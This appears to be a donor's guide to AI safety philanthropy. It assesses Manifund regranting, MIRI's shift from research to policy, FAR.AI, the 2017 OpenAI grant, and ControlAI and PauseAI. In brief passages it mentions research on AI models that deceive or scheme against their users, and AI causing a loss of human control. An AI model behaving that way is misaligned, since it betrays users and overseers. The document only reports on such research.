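Across all its programmes, Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025 and moved about $3 million more in the first half of 2026. By 28 November 2026 it had sent a total of $18 million to 520 projects, and regrantors had directed $5.64 million of that. After its first year, Manifund aimed to move $10 million to $100 million in 2024 alone, according to its *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*.

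Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation, because giving a talented person a budget is simpler than hiring and managing them. That may be true, but Manifund has never had enough money to test it. It asked for at least $2 million for the 2026 programme and ideally $5 million, which would allow budgets of $200,000 for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 for 20 others.

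### Three grants and their results

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to know whether alignment researchers could learn something useful from how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and regrantor who had mentored Hoogland, decided to fund the project. Two other regrantors contributed because of his endorsement, and a fourth also gave, bringing the total to $143,200. Hoogland says that the money let the team start months earlier, and that the regrantors' public explanations of why they gave helped it raise more. The team became the research group Timaeus, which received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and later merged with another group, Resolution. Coefficient Giving then made a $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety.

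Manifund treats the first grants as if they had bought shares in a startup. It calculates that the $143,200 has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. This is good evidence that the regrantors spotted early what a large funder later valued, but it measures what that funder paid rather than how much safer AI has become. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, thought that Timaeus would probably have raised its later money anyway. If so, the regrantors let Timaeus start some months earlier, which is valuable only if the research turns out to matter.

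ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, ran part-time on $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it about $37,000 in 2023 and 2024. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting. The newsletter grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. It now has five full-time staff and larger funders. According to Becker, ChinaTalk had been underfunded because donors lacked expertise on China and feared the politics. That is a more convincing reason to think the grant made a difference than the newsletter's later growth.

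A grant to update an overview of AI safety research did less well. Gavin Leech had co-written the popular 2023 edition and asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to write a new one. Nanda and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, quickly gave $9,000, then Open Philanthropy added $5,000 and other donors $12,000. The new edition came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the old one. Leech had also planned a polished report for policymakers if he raised the full amount, but he did not produce it, and the spare money went towards the next edition. Richardson would still have made the grant, but Nanda was less convinced it had been a good one. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, an advertisement for the programme, simplifies the story to Nanda giving $8,000 and the large funder paying for the rest.

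Manifund chose its six favourite grants with help from Claude, which ranked grants by how well they had turned out. Six successes out of 331 regrants don't show how many of the others failed, but the full list is public, so an outsider could check, as Sempere did for the Long-Term Future Fund.

### Giving $50 or $500

Small donors can open an account on the same site, add money, and divide it between projects and regrantors. Manifund keeps 5%, according to its *Ways to give*, so a $500 gift leaves $475. Donors who support a regrantor cannot veto that person's grants.

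A gift of $475 is about a fourteenth of the median regrant, so it can noticeably help a small project, but it may displace a regrantor's money. Donors who trust that regrantor could give to them directly and save themselves the reading. Other donors should look for projects that no regrantor wants to fund. All donors should ask what extra money would pay for, since some late donors to Leech's overview ended up funding the following year's edition.

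The comments are useful even to people who give elsewhere. Michael Dickens, the donor who writes about AI safety giving, has given $15,701 to four projects through Manifund, in amounts from $50 to $5,000. He asked one team how it would find an audience for the messages it wanted to test, and warned that another project might make AI more dangerous. He found donating through the site "kind of a pain", but did it anyway because its proposals contained information he could not find on the groups' own websites.

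Regrantors' comments sometimes include useful information as well as praise. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone Infrastructure $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, and he wrote that he had meant to spend the budget on individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their users. A small donor who wants to support that work could ask him which researchers he had in mind.

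Manifund's staff also comment. One of them, Caroline Ellison, spoke to an organiser of PauseAI Canada, then wrote that she was unsure how much advocacy in Canada mattered but that the group had very little money. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the hedge fund at the centre of the FTX fraud, and went to prison for her part in it. She started at Manifund in July 2026 under the name "Carol". Chen revealed her identity in September, explaining that he believes in redemption. Donors may agree with him and still dislike the two months of secrecy, especially on a site that advertises that everything about it is public.

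### One judge or several

Manifund's best argument for part-time regrantors is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. For example, if a professional has $1 million to grant, the first $100,000 might do 10 units of good, the next $100,000 might do 9, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. If five part-timers granted the last $500,000 instead, and each did 6 units of good with $100,000, that money would do 30 units of good rather than 15, and the total would rise to 70.

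This works only if the part-timers know of projects that the professional has missed, and Manifund's record on that is mixed. The largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, a research group that got $365,000 from five regrantors, and Lightcone Infrastructure got $135,000 from four. Manifund itself advises that large funders should already know about any group that has raised more than $1 million, as Lightcone has. Some of Lightcone's backers replied that it struggles to get money from the usual funders. Other choices were unusual. Few committees would have approved the $97,000 that Leech, himself a regrantor, put towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI.

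Regrantors can also share blind spots. When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, commenters pointed out that most of the first 14 regrantors came from the United States, many from the San Francisco Bay Area. Manifund agreed and asked for suggestions. It now considers location when choosing regrantors, and in 2026 Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney.

Local knowledge is hard to separate from favouritism. Hubinger could judge Hoogland early because he had mentored him, and Manifund says it would rather see Hubinger fund people he has mentored than the established programme that trains them. That preference would also suit a regrantor who just wanted to help friends. At the launch, one commenter asked whether it was "corrupt" that Chen's wife, Rachel Weinberg, had a $50,000 budget and no grantmaking experience. Chen answered that she was building the website and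 needed to use it for real, that the main donor knew in advance, and that people should judge her by her grants. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had been reluctant to accept. Others thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough to test a website, which seems right. The money did some good, since she was one of the regrantors who funded Timaeus, but she followed Hubinger in doing so, which makes the grant better evidence of his judgement than of hers.

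Manifund publishes every grant, which is a partial safeguard against conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, for instance, she disclosed that her employer was working with it. But readers can take a friendship into account only if the regrantor mentions it. Manifund also limits when regrantors can fund projects they are involved in, and says it holds those grants to a higher standard.

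A more serious problem arises when a project could do harm. Stefan Schubert raised it in a comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* (2022), an essay that argued for having more independent funders. As in the S-process, one enthusiast is enough to fund a project that everyone else thinks dangerous. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each of *n* regrantors has an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is

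1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 5%, this probability is 49% for 13 regrantors and over 99% for 100. A committee of 13 that needed a majority would almost never make the mistake.

The same formula also supports regranting. If a project is excellent but each regrantor has only a 5% chance of seeing it, 13 regrantors have a 49% chance of funding it, while the committee would almost certainly turn it down. Whether it matters more to fund excellent projects or to block harmful ones depends on the project. The worst likely result of a $2,000 travel grant is a wasted trip, so a single judge is enough. Research that might speed up dangerous AI deserves a second opinion, which Manifund's staff can provide by using their veto. If they stopped half of the harmful projects that reached them, the 49% chance of funding such a project would fall to about 24%, but they would have to overrule experts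 they usually defer to.

Regrantors also read each other's comments, so their judgements aren't independent. A public warning can stop a bad grant, but an endorsement from someone as respected as Hubinger can attract money from people who haven't looked closely at the project.

Openness has another drawback, which came up when a commenter on the Future Fund's 2022 report asked for a list of its regrantors. Others replied that applicants could study a regrantor's blog and write the perfect pitch, and that regrantors would start to suspect everyone who was nice to them. Manifund publishes both its regrantors' names and their reasons for each grant, so its applicants can tailor pitches in this way. It also refers people to other funders if their work is too sensitive to publish, which leaves the site with projects that are easy to explain in public. Its main answer to tailored pitches is that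 regrantors should look for projects instead of waiting for proposals, as Nanda did when he asked Forethought to apply. A small donor can put more weight on a grant when the regrantor already knew the recipient's work, and less when the regrantor's comment mainly repeats the proposal.

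## Giving to alignment research: MIRI, FAR.AI and OpenAI

Donors can also give directly to a research organisation instead of through a fund or regrantor. MIRI, FAR.AI and OpenAI have all received money meant to make advanced AI safer. MIRI has depended on individual donors for over twenty years and has changed its aim several times. FAR.AI, which opened in 2022, gets most of its money from large funders. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million.

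### MIRI's money and research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what people now call alignment. In the winter of 2005–06 it raised money through a $100,000 matching challenge led by the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

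By April 2026, 4,872 people and organisations had given to MIRI, but a few of them supplied most of the money. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4.4 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Together these sums equal 58% of all donations to MIRI from 2010 to 2024. The table adds up the yearly tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

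| Years | Gifts, $ million | Spending, $ million | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2016 | 8.9 | 8.0 | Building a community, then mathematical theory from 2013 |
| 2017–2020 | 23.5 | 19.5 | A new, more engineering-heavy research programme |
| 2021 | 25.8 | 6.8 | Looking for a new plan |
| 2022–2024 | 3.4 | 18.7 | Looking for a new plan, then policy and communications |

Smaller donors mattered most in the early years. MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors (Soares, *2015 MIRI summer fundraiser*), equal to 38% of what MIRI spent that year.

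Most of MIRI's published research is theory about how an ideal reasoner would behave. Its best-known result, Logical Induction (2016), is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. A later series, Embedded Agency, describes the problems a reasoner faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. Infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. These ideas still interest some alignment researchers, but they provide little guidance on how to train the language models that companies now sell.

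MIRI's leaders had higher hopes for a project they began in 2017. They wanted to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on the training method behind today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

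MIRI spent $19.5 million over the four years of that push, some of it on other research. The failure doesn't prove that the gifts were a mistake, since basic research often fails, and MIRI stopped when its leaders lost hope. But in 2018 it had begun keeping its research private by default, to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI. Outsiders therefore can't tell how promising the project was, and other researchers could learn little from its failure.

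### From research to a campaign for a halt

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed direction in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained why in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024). He thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed before someone built smarter-than-human AI. The release of ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research and aim for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon thought this plan was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to work than any other he knew of.

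One colleague dissented in the same post, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. This person wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading scientific advisers and AI companies than from public campaigns. Most readers who commented welcomed the change, but one predicted that MIRI would fail in politics and put people off technical research.

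The new work is much more visible than the old. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to stop the AI race. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinemas and for outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign's video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. Donors can watch the video and judge it themselves, which they could not do with unpublished mathematics, but it is no easier for them to find out whether the campaign brings a treaty closer.

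MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019, because of the large gifts it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans (*MIRI's 2024 end of year update*). In December 2025 it asked for $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and spend about $8 million in 2026, and it wanted enough in reserve to cover two years of spending (MIRI, 2025). About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it.

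MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the $6 million, and that Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. The December gifts may therefore have displaced some of the anonymous donor's money, though the December donors could not have known that.

The gifts brought MIRI's reserves to roughly $26 million before 2026 spending, enough for more than three years at the planned rate. Anyone thinking of giving now may want to ask what more money would let MIRI do that it can't already afford.

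### When an organisation changes its aim

MIRI spent the money it received in 2016 from donors who wanted to support mathematics on that work. It is harder to judge whether a gift served its purpose when the plan changes before all the money is spent. The anonymous investor's 2021 gift, which MIRI had described as a contribution to its research programme, allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2024 and the last $5.6 million from 2025. By then, MIRI was mainly promoting a book and a treaty. The donor may well have approved of the change, but outsiders can't tell.

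Buterin also gave cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned about AI, in 2021. He expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million by selling it. The institute raised about $500 million and turned to political advocacy, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026).

A promise never to change course would have served MIRI's donors badly, because the staff would have had to spend millions on research they no longer believed in. But MIRI did owe donors prompt news of the change and an honest account of what their earlier money had achieved. It did well at keeping them informed, announcing the failure in December 2020 and holding no fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled.

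Its account of the earlier work is much less detailed. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over the last several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter would have accepted the hours spent and the general type of work. This was a modest request, and a charity that asks the public for millions should be able to meet it.

Many earlier donors seem to have accepted the new aim. In December 2025, 155 repeat donors gave 62% of the money. The figures can't show how many others stopped giving because of the change. A large donor can attach written conditions to a gift, but few charities will negotiate over a $1,000 gift. Small donors are better off giving one year at a time and reading the latest plan before each gift.

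### What a small gift adds at FAR.AI

FAR.AI runs experiments on AI models, for example to find ways to make them fail, and holds workshops for researchers and officials. It secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main funders were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an AI industry body supports. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. It hopes to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, an ambitious target, though it will be hard to judge whether FAR.AI has met it without a definition of a breakthrough.

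A $1,000 gift is 1/30,000 of those commitments. FAR.AI still asks for small gifts, arguing on its page *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone* that they send "a powerful signal to our partners" that people care enough about AI safety to pay for it. This argument is weak for a research group. Politicians may count an advocacy group's supporters, but Coefficient Giving has its own staff to assess research and little reason to care how many people sent $50. On the same page, FAR.AI offers to discuss what a gift would make possible that otherwise might not happen. Donors should accept and ask which position or project has no funder.

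A gift of $1,000 would fund an independent researcher on $50,000 a year for a week, a small group with an annual budget of $600,000 for about 15 hours, or METR, which spent $8.2 million in 2024 (ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*), for about an hour. But an hour of an excellent team's work may be worth more than a week of a poor researcher's. A better reason to prefer the small project is that it may have no other funder.

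That reason doesn't always hold, because large funders may have considered the project and turned it down. Suppose 100 small projects need money and 30 of them are good. If large funders fund half of the good ones and none of the others, 15 of the remaining 85 are good, or 18%. If they fund 90% of the good ones, only 3 of the remaining 73 are good, or 4%. As large funders get better at finding good small projects, the unfunded ones get worse on average. A donor who knows the researcher can still pick out the exceptions, but one who picks at random from a list of unfunded projects will usually do worse than a fund.

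### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years from March 2017. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the grant was mainly a way to form a close relationship with one of the organisations building the most advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought these organisations would decide how much safety research took place, how seriously others took it and what governments heard about it. It saw only OpenAI and DeepMind as clearly in this group. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

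Seven months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it had given OpenAI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought that OpenAI mainly gained Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

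OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. The Amodeis left and co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Open Philanthropy was clearly right about how important OpenAI would become, but it is much less certain that the grant made OpenAI safer.

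Participants in a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, debated what OpenAI would have done without Open Philanthropy's money. One participant, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started up anyway and would probably have raised its next round sooner. Altman apparently approached the deal more as an invitation than a sale.

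Another participant compared OpenAI's early research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. If OpenAI could already afford *n* draws, a further $30 million raised its chance of success by

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> × (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>)

The grant would have added 26 percentage points if OpenAI had no other money, 9.5 points if it already had $100 million, and almost nothing if it had $1 billion. OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, so the grant may have made little difference if OpenAI could have collected that money. The first participant rejected the model because investors also pay for a good story and smaller successes along the way. That makes it even less likely that OpenAI's survival depended on this grant.

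People also disagree about how much faster AI progress would be acceptable in exchange for more safety. One defender of the grant thought it would be an excellent trade if it made the AI race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit. Nobody has measured the grant's effect on either speed or focus. The defender also thought the money mattered less than the people who went to work at OpenAI, some of them encouraged by the grant, and guessed that such staff had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. If that is even roughly right, the endorsement Hoffman criticised could have done far more harm than the $30 million.

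Karnofsky has defended the grant as a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he rejects the idea that OpenAI is simply a negative force. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then to alignment over four years, which some people saw as a return on the grant. But if OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, that fifth would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in 2024.

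The grant's main benefit was supposed to be influence on the board, which outsiders can hardly trace. The case that the grant helped looks weak, though not refuted, given how much harm an endorsement could do. Small donors have even less reason to copy it, because they wouldn't get a board seat for $1,000.

### What research money pays for

Most of the money goes to staff. MIRI forecast spending about $8.1 million in 2026, including $5.4 million on staff. In 2024 it paid Yudkowsky $599,970 and ten other senior staff between about $160,000 and $297,000 each, before benefits. A $1,000 donation covers a little over one working day for someone earning $200,000 a year, excluding overheads such as office space and accounting. These salaries are high for a charity but ordinary or low for people AI companies want to hire.

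A theorist needs little besides a salary. People who train models, or test them for dangerous behaviour, also need computer chips.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley | $2,587,634 over three years |
| An extension of MATS for up to 10 mentors and trainees | $709,567 |
| One year of METR (2024) | $8.2 million |
| One year of MIRI (2024) | $6.5 million |

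Open Philanthropy paid for the first two. The Berkeley grant comes to about $860,000 a year, enough to pay four researchers at MIRI's rates.

MATS pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. The extension cost at least $71,000 a person, so $1,000 would have covered about five days of a year-long place at that price. A gift for training can lead to ten years of useful research, but it is wasted if the trainee leaves the field. Since Coefficient already funds MATS generously, a small donor would probably do more good by supporting a single trainee whose funding has run out.

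### Objections to funding research

Some alignment research makes AI more capable as well as safer. FAR.AI hopes its work will prove as transformative as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop that method, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A donor who fears fast progress might not want to fund research that could have a similar effect.

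A common reply is that AI companies spend so much on capabilities that a small group can add little to the total. Suppose the companies spend 100 times as much on capabilities as everyone spends on safety, and each dollar of safety research also advances capabilities as much as 50 cents of the companies' own spending. In percentage terms, that dollar increases safety work 200 times as much as capabilities work. This is reassuring about routine research, but a single idea can advance capabilities far out of proportion to its cost. MIRI responded by keeping its work secret, which made it almost impossible for donors to assess. It seems better to fund research that is less likely to improve products, such as ways to detect deception or to check a company's claims about its models.

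Another objection is that companies will ignore the results. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards self-improving AI. Anthropic's alignment lead admitted that the company had no clear way to align such systems, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). This shows that the research is badly needed, but also that companies keep building without it. FAR.AI says its findings have already influenced safety practices at major AI companies, though its announcement gives no examples.

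These two objections are hard to avoid together, because companies most readily adopt safety research that improves their products, and that research is also the most likely to speed them up. Donors who want to avoid both problems could fund work that someone other than the companies will use. The colleague who disagreed with Bourgon proposed research on safety standards for this reason, since a government could adopt the standards whether or not the companies liked them. FAR.AI's governance team plans similar work on methods for verifying developers' safety claims. Such work still depends on governments deciding to act.

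The objection most relevant to small donors is that governments and companies now fund alignment research themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew over 800 applicants from 42 countries and funded 60 of them. One project, by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere, uses incentive theory to study how to control AI systems. Another, at Stanford, tries to make training outcomes more predictable.

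This weakens the case for sending $1,000 to a well-connected laboratory, but some good projects may still lack money. The reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals and turned down 41. Some probably deserved rejection, and others may have lost only because the budget ran out. A donor who finds an alignment researcher asking for money on Manifund could ask whether the researcher applied to the Alignment Project, how far the application got and what the reviewers thought.

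## Giving to advocacy groups: ControlAI and PauseAI

Safety standards achieve little unless governments adopt them. ControlAI and PauseAI try to get governments to act, and both want far more than standards. ControlAI seeks an international ban on superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at almost all intellectual work), and mainly works by explaining the danger to lawmakers. PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses work on the most advanced general-purpose AI, and mainly organises voters to press lawmakers. PauseAI US shares much of PauseAI's aim but is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

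| | ControlAI | PauseAI | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Briefing lawmakers | National groups and marches outside the US | US local groups, protests and volunteer lobbying |
| Staff | 9 to 15 | A small paid team and many volunteers | 3 |
| Money | Wants $50 million a year | Under $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | Planned to spend about $295,000 a year in late 2024 |
| Smallest gift | $100,000 in spring 2026 | Any size | Any size |

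### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started in October 2023 and campaigned on several issues, including deepfakes, before narrowing its work to extinction risk at the end of 2024. Its staff approach lawmakers much as a company approaches customers. They email lawmakers they have never met, explain the danger in a meeting, and then ask them to sign a public statement. Later they ask signatories to give speeches or propose laws. They count how many lawmakers reach each stage, so even a new recruit can tell whether a change of approach has worked.

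This method is supposed to produce results without well-connected lobbyists. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give Canada as their best example in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). One employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers there in about half a year, and the Canadian Parliament then held several hearings on AI risk.

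| Country | Staff | Meetings | Signatories | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About 3 | Over 160 | 125 by 5 May 2026 | Two House of Lords debates, a proposed amendment and 21 public declarations by lawmakers |
| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers in about nine months | Several MPs, total unclear | Parliamentary hearings |
| US | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at over 90 offices | No figure | No figure |

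Most of these numbers come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026.

That summary calls the group's budget small but gives no figure, so an outsider can only estimate what a briefing costs. Three UK advisers working for 16 months add up to four years of work, which makes about 40 meetings and 31 signatures per adviser per year. If each adviser costs $150,000 a year including overheads, a meeting costs about $3,750 and a signature about $4,800. Counting all twelve staff for 15 months at the same rate gives a total of $2.25 million, or about $8,000 for each of the 279 lawmakers. But those staff also courted journalists and ran a public campaign, so the true cost of a briefing probably lies between the two estimates, either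 of which is cheap if briefings change policy.

### From a signature to a vote

The British statement warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not ask for a ban, so a lawmaker could sign it and still oppose one. The Canadian version asks Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI", according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. A Canadian signature is therefore better evidence that a lawmaker supports ControlAI's actual goal.

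About 48.5% of the British lawmakers who had a meeting and were not already supporters signed afterward. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 signatures probably came without a meeting. Some lawmakers signed by email, and lgonza attributes perhaps five to ten signatures to messages from constituents. The campaign may have gathered its own momentum, or signing may not require much conviction.

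The most concrete result so far is an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a government report on what might cause such an emergency, including superintelligence. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. About 46 of the 650 MPs are among the campaign's signatories, so they cannot pass anything without support from the government or many other MPs.

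lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruits lawmakers unusually quickly. The table takes four of the campaigns and divides the signatures by the time that staff spent on parliamentary work.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
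| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

By this measure ControlAI does well but does not clearly beat Zero Hour, which also had many volunteers. ControlAI had the harder start, since hardly any politician had heard of its issue. But recruiting speed is a poor guide to whether a campaign will win. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask recruited the slowest of the campaigns in the table and won the most. It asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, but some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

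Politicians who sign can also lose their seats at an election. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of more than 130 MPs, but the group fell to 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has some protection because it has recruited from several parties.

A bigger problem is that ControlAI has mostly persuaded backbenchers, while companies talk to the ministers who write government policy. Between late 2024 and late 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. This does not prove undue influence, since ministers meet companies for many good reasons.

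lgonza nevertheless calls further funding for ControlAI one of the most cost-effective options available. The comparison cannot support that, because it includes neither ControlAI's spending nor a single change in the law. Its authors also belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

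### The $50 million plan

ControlAI says $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of securing an international ban, and $500 million about 30%. With the smaller budget, it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, copy its British work in the other G7 countries, and spend $16 million on advertising. Miotti and colleagues expect the advertisements to get roughly 2 billion views in the US, and think a person has to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Two billion views would average about eight per American adult, though ControlAI would more likely show the advertisements more often to a smaller group.

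The plan was originally titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, and commenters objected that nothing in it supported the 10%. According to a footnote, the figure came mostly from gut feeling. One author explained that two of them had thought through the main obstacles, guessed separately and reached similar numbers. The authors changed the title.

The footnote lists six obstacles. To reach 10% overall, ControlAI would need about a 68% chance of getting past each one, given that it had passed the ones before. At 50% each, the total falls to 1.6%. Some of the six look manageable, such as keeping a healthy culture while hiring fast. The last requires either that the US, China and other major powers join a ban and try to enforce it, or that a coalition be strong enough to deter any country that refuses. A 68% chance seems generous for that obstacle. The author fairly warned that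 people can lower any such estimate by adding more obstacles, but ControlAI listed these six itself. Even a 1% chance might justify $50 million to someone who thinks extinction is likely. But the 10% estimate is not a reliable way to compare ControlAI with other groups.

Most readers cannot give to ControlAI. In spring 2026 it invited individuals to get in touch about gifts of $100,000 or more, if they could easily afford it, and said it was "currently not set up to receive smaller donations". The word "currently" suggests this is temporary, so a smaller donor could email to ask whether it has changed. One commenter thought turning away small donors was a mistake for a group that wants a mass movement, because hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 to $20 a month would bring both money and democratic legitimacy.

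People with less money can give time. ControlAI's website helps them write to their representatives, and about 2,000 supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks.

### PauseAI's local groups

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that lobbying is not enough. A politician might believe a ControlAI briefing and still do nothing, because no voter has ever written to her about AI and an industry that her government is courting would object. In Brussels in February 2026, they met Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support.

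PauseAI wants to provide that support. Its organisers train volunteers, who start local groups and train others. Some of this work is meant to help only after a shock, such as a serious AI accident, when many people may suddenly want to act and volunteers in an existing network can tell them how.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group. By June 2026 it had more than 15 national groups, and around 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. National groups choose their own activities but must keep to a common mission and code of conduct, and the central team can withdraw their right to use the name. The groups report these results:

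- **UK:** About 60 politicians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over testing of its models. Miller (2026), in *One Year of PauseAI UK*, counts 63 signatures on the group's letter. In February 2026 about 300 people joined a London march, the largest AI safety protest up to then. PauseAI's first protest, in 2023, drew a handful.
- **Germany:** Volunteers briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed a call for limits on dangerous AI.
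- **France:** The group has more than 100 paying members and pays its own staff. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers in one campaign.
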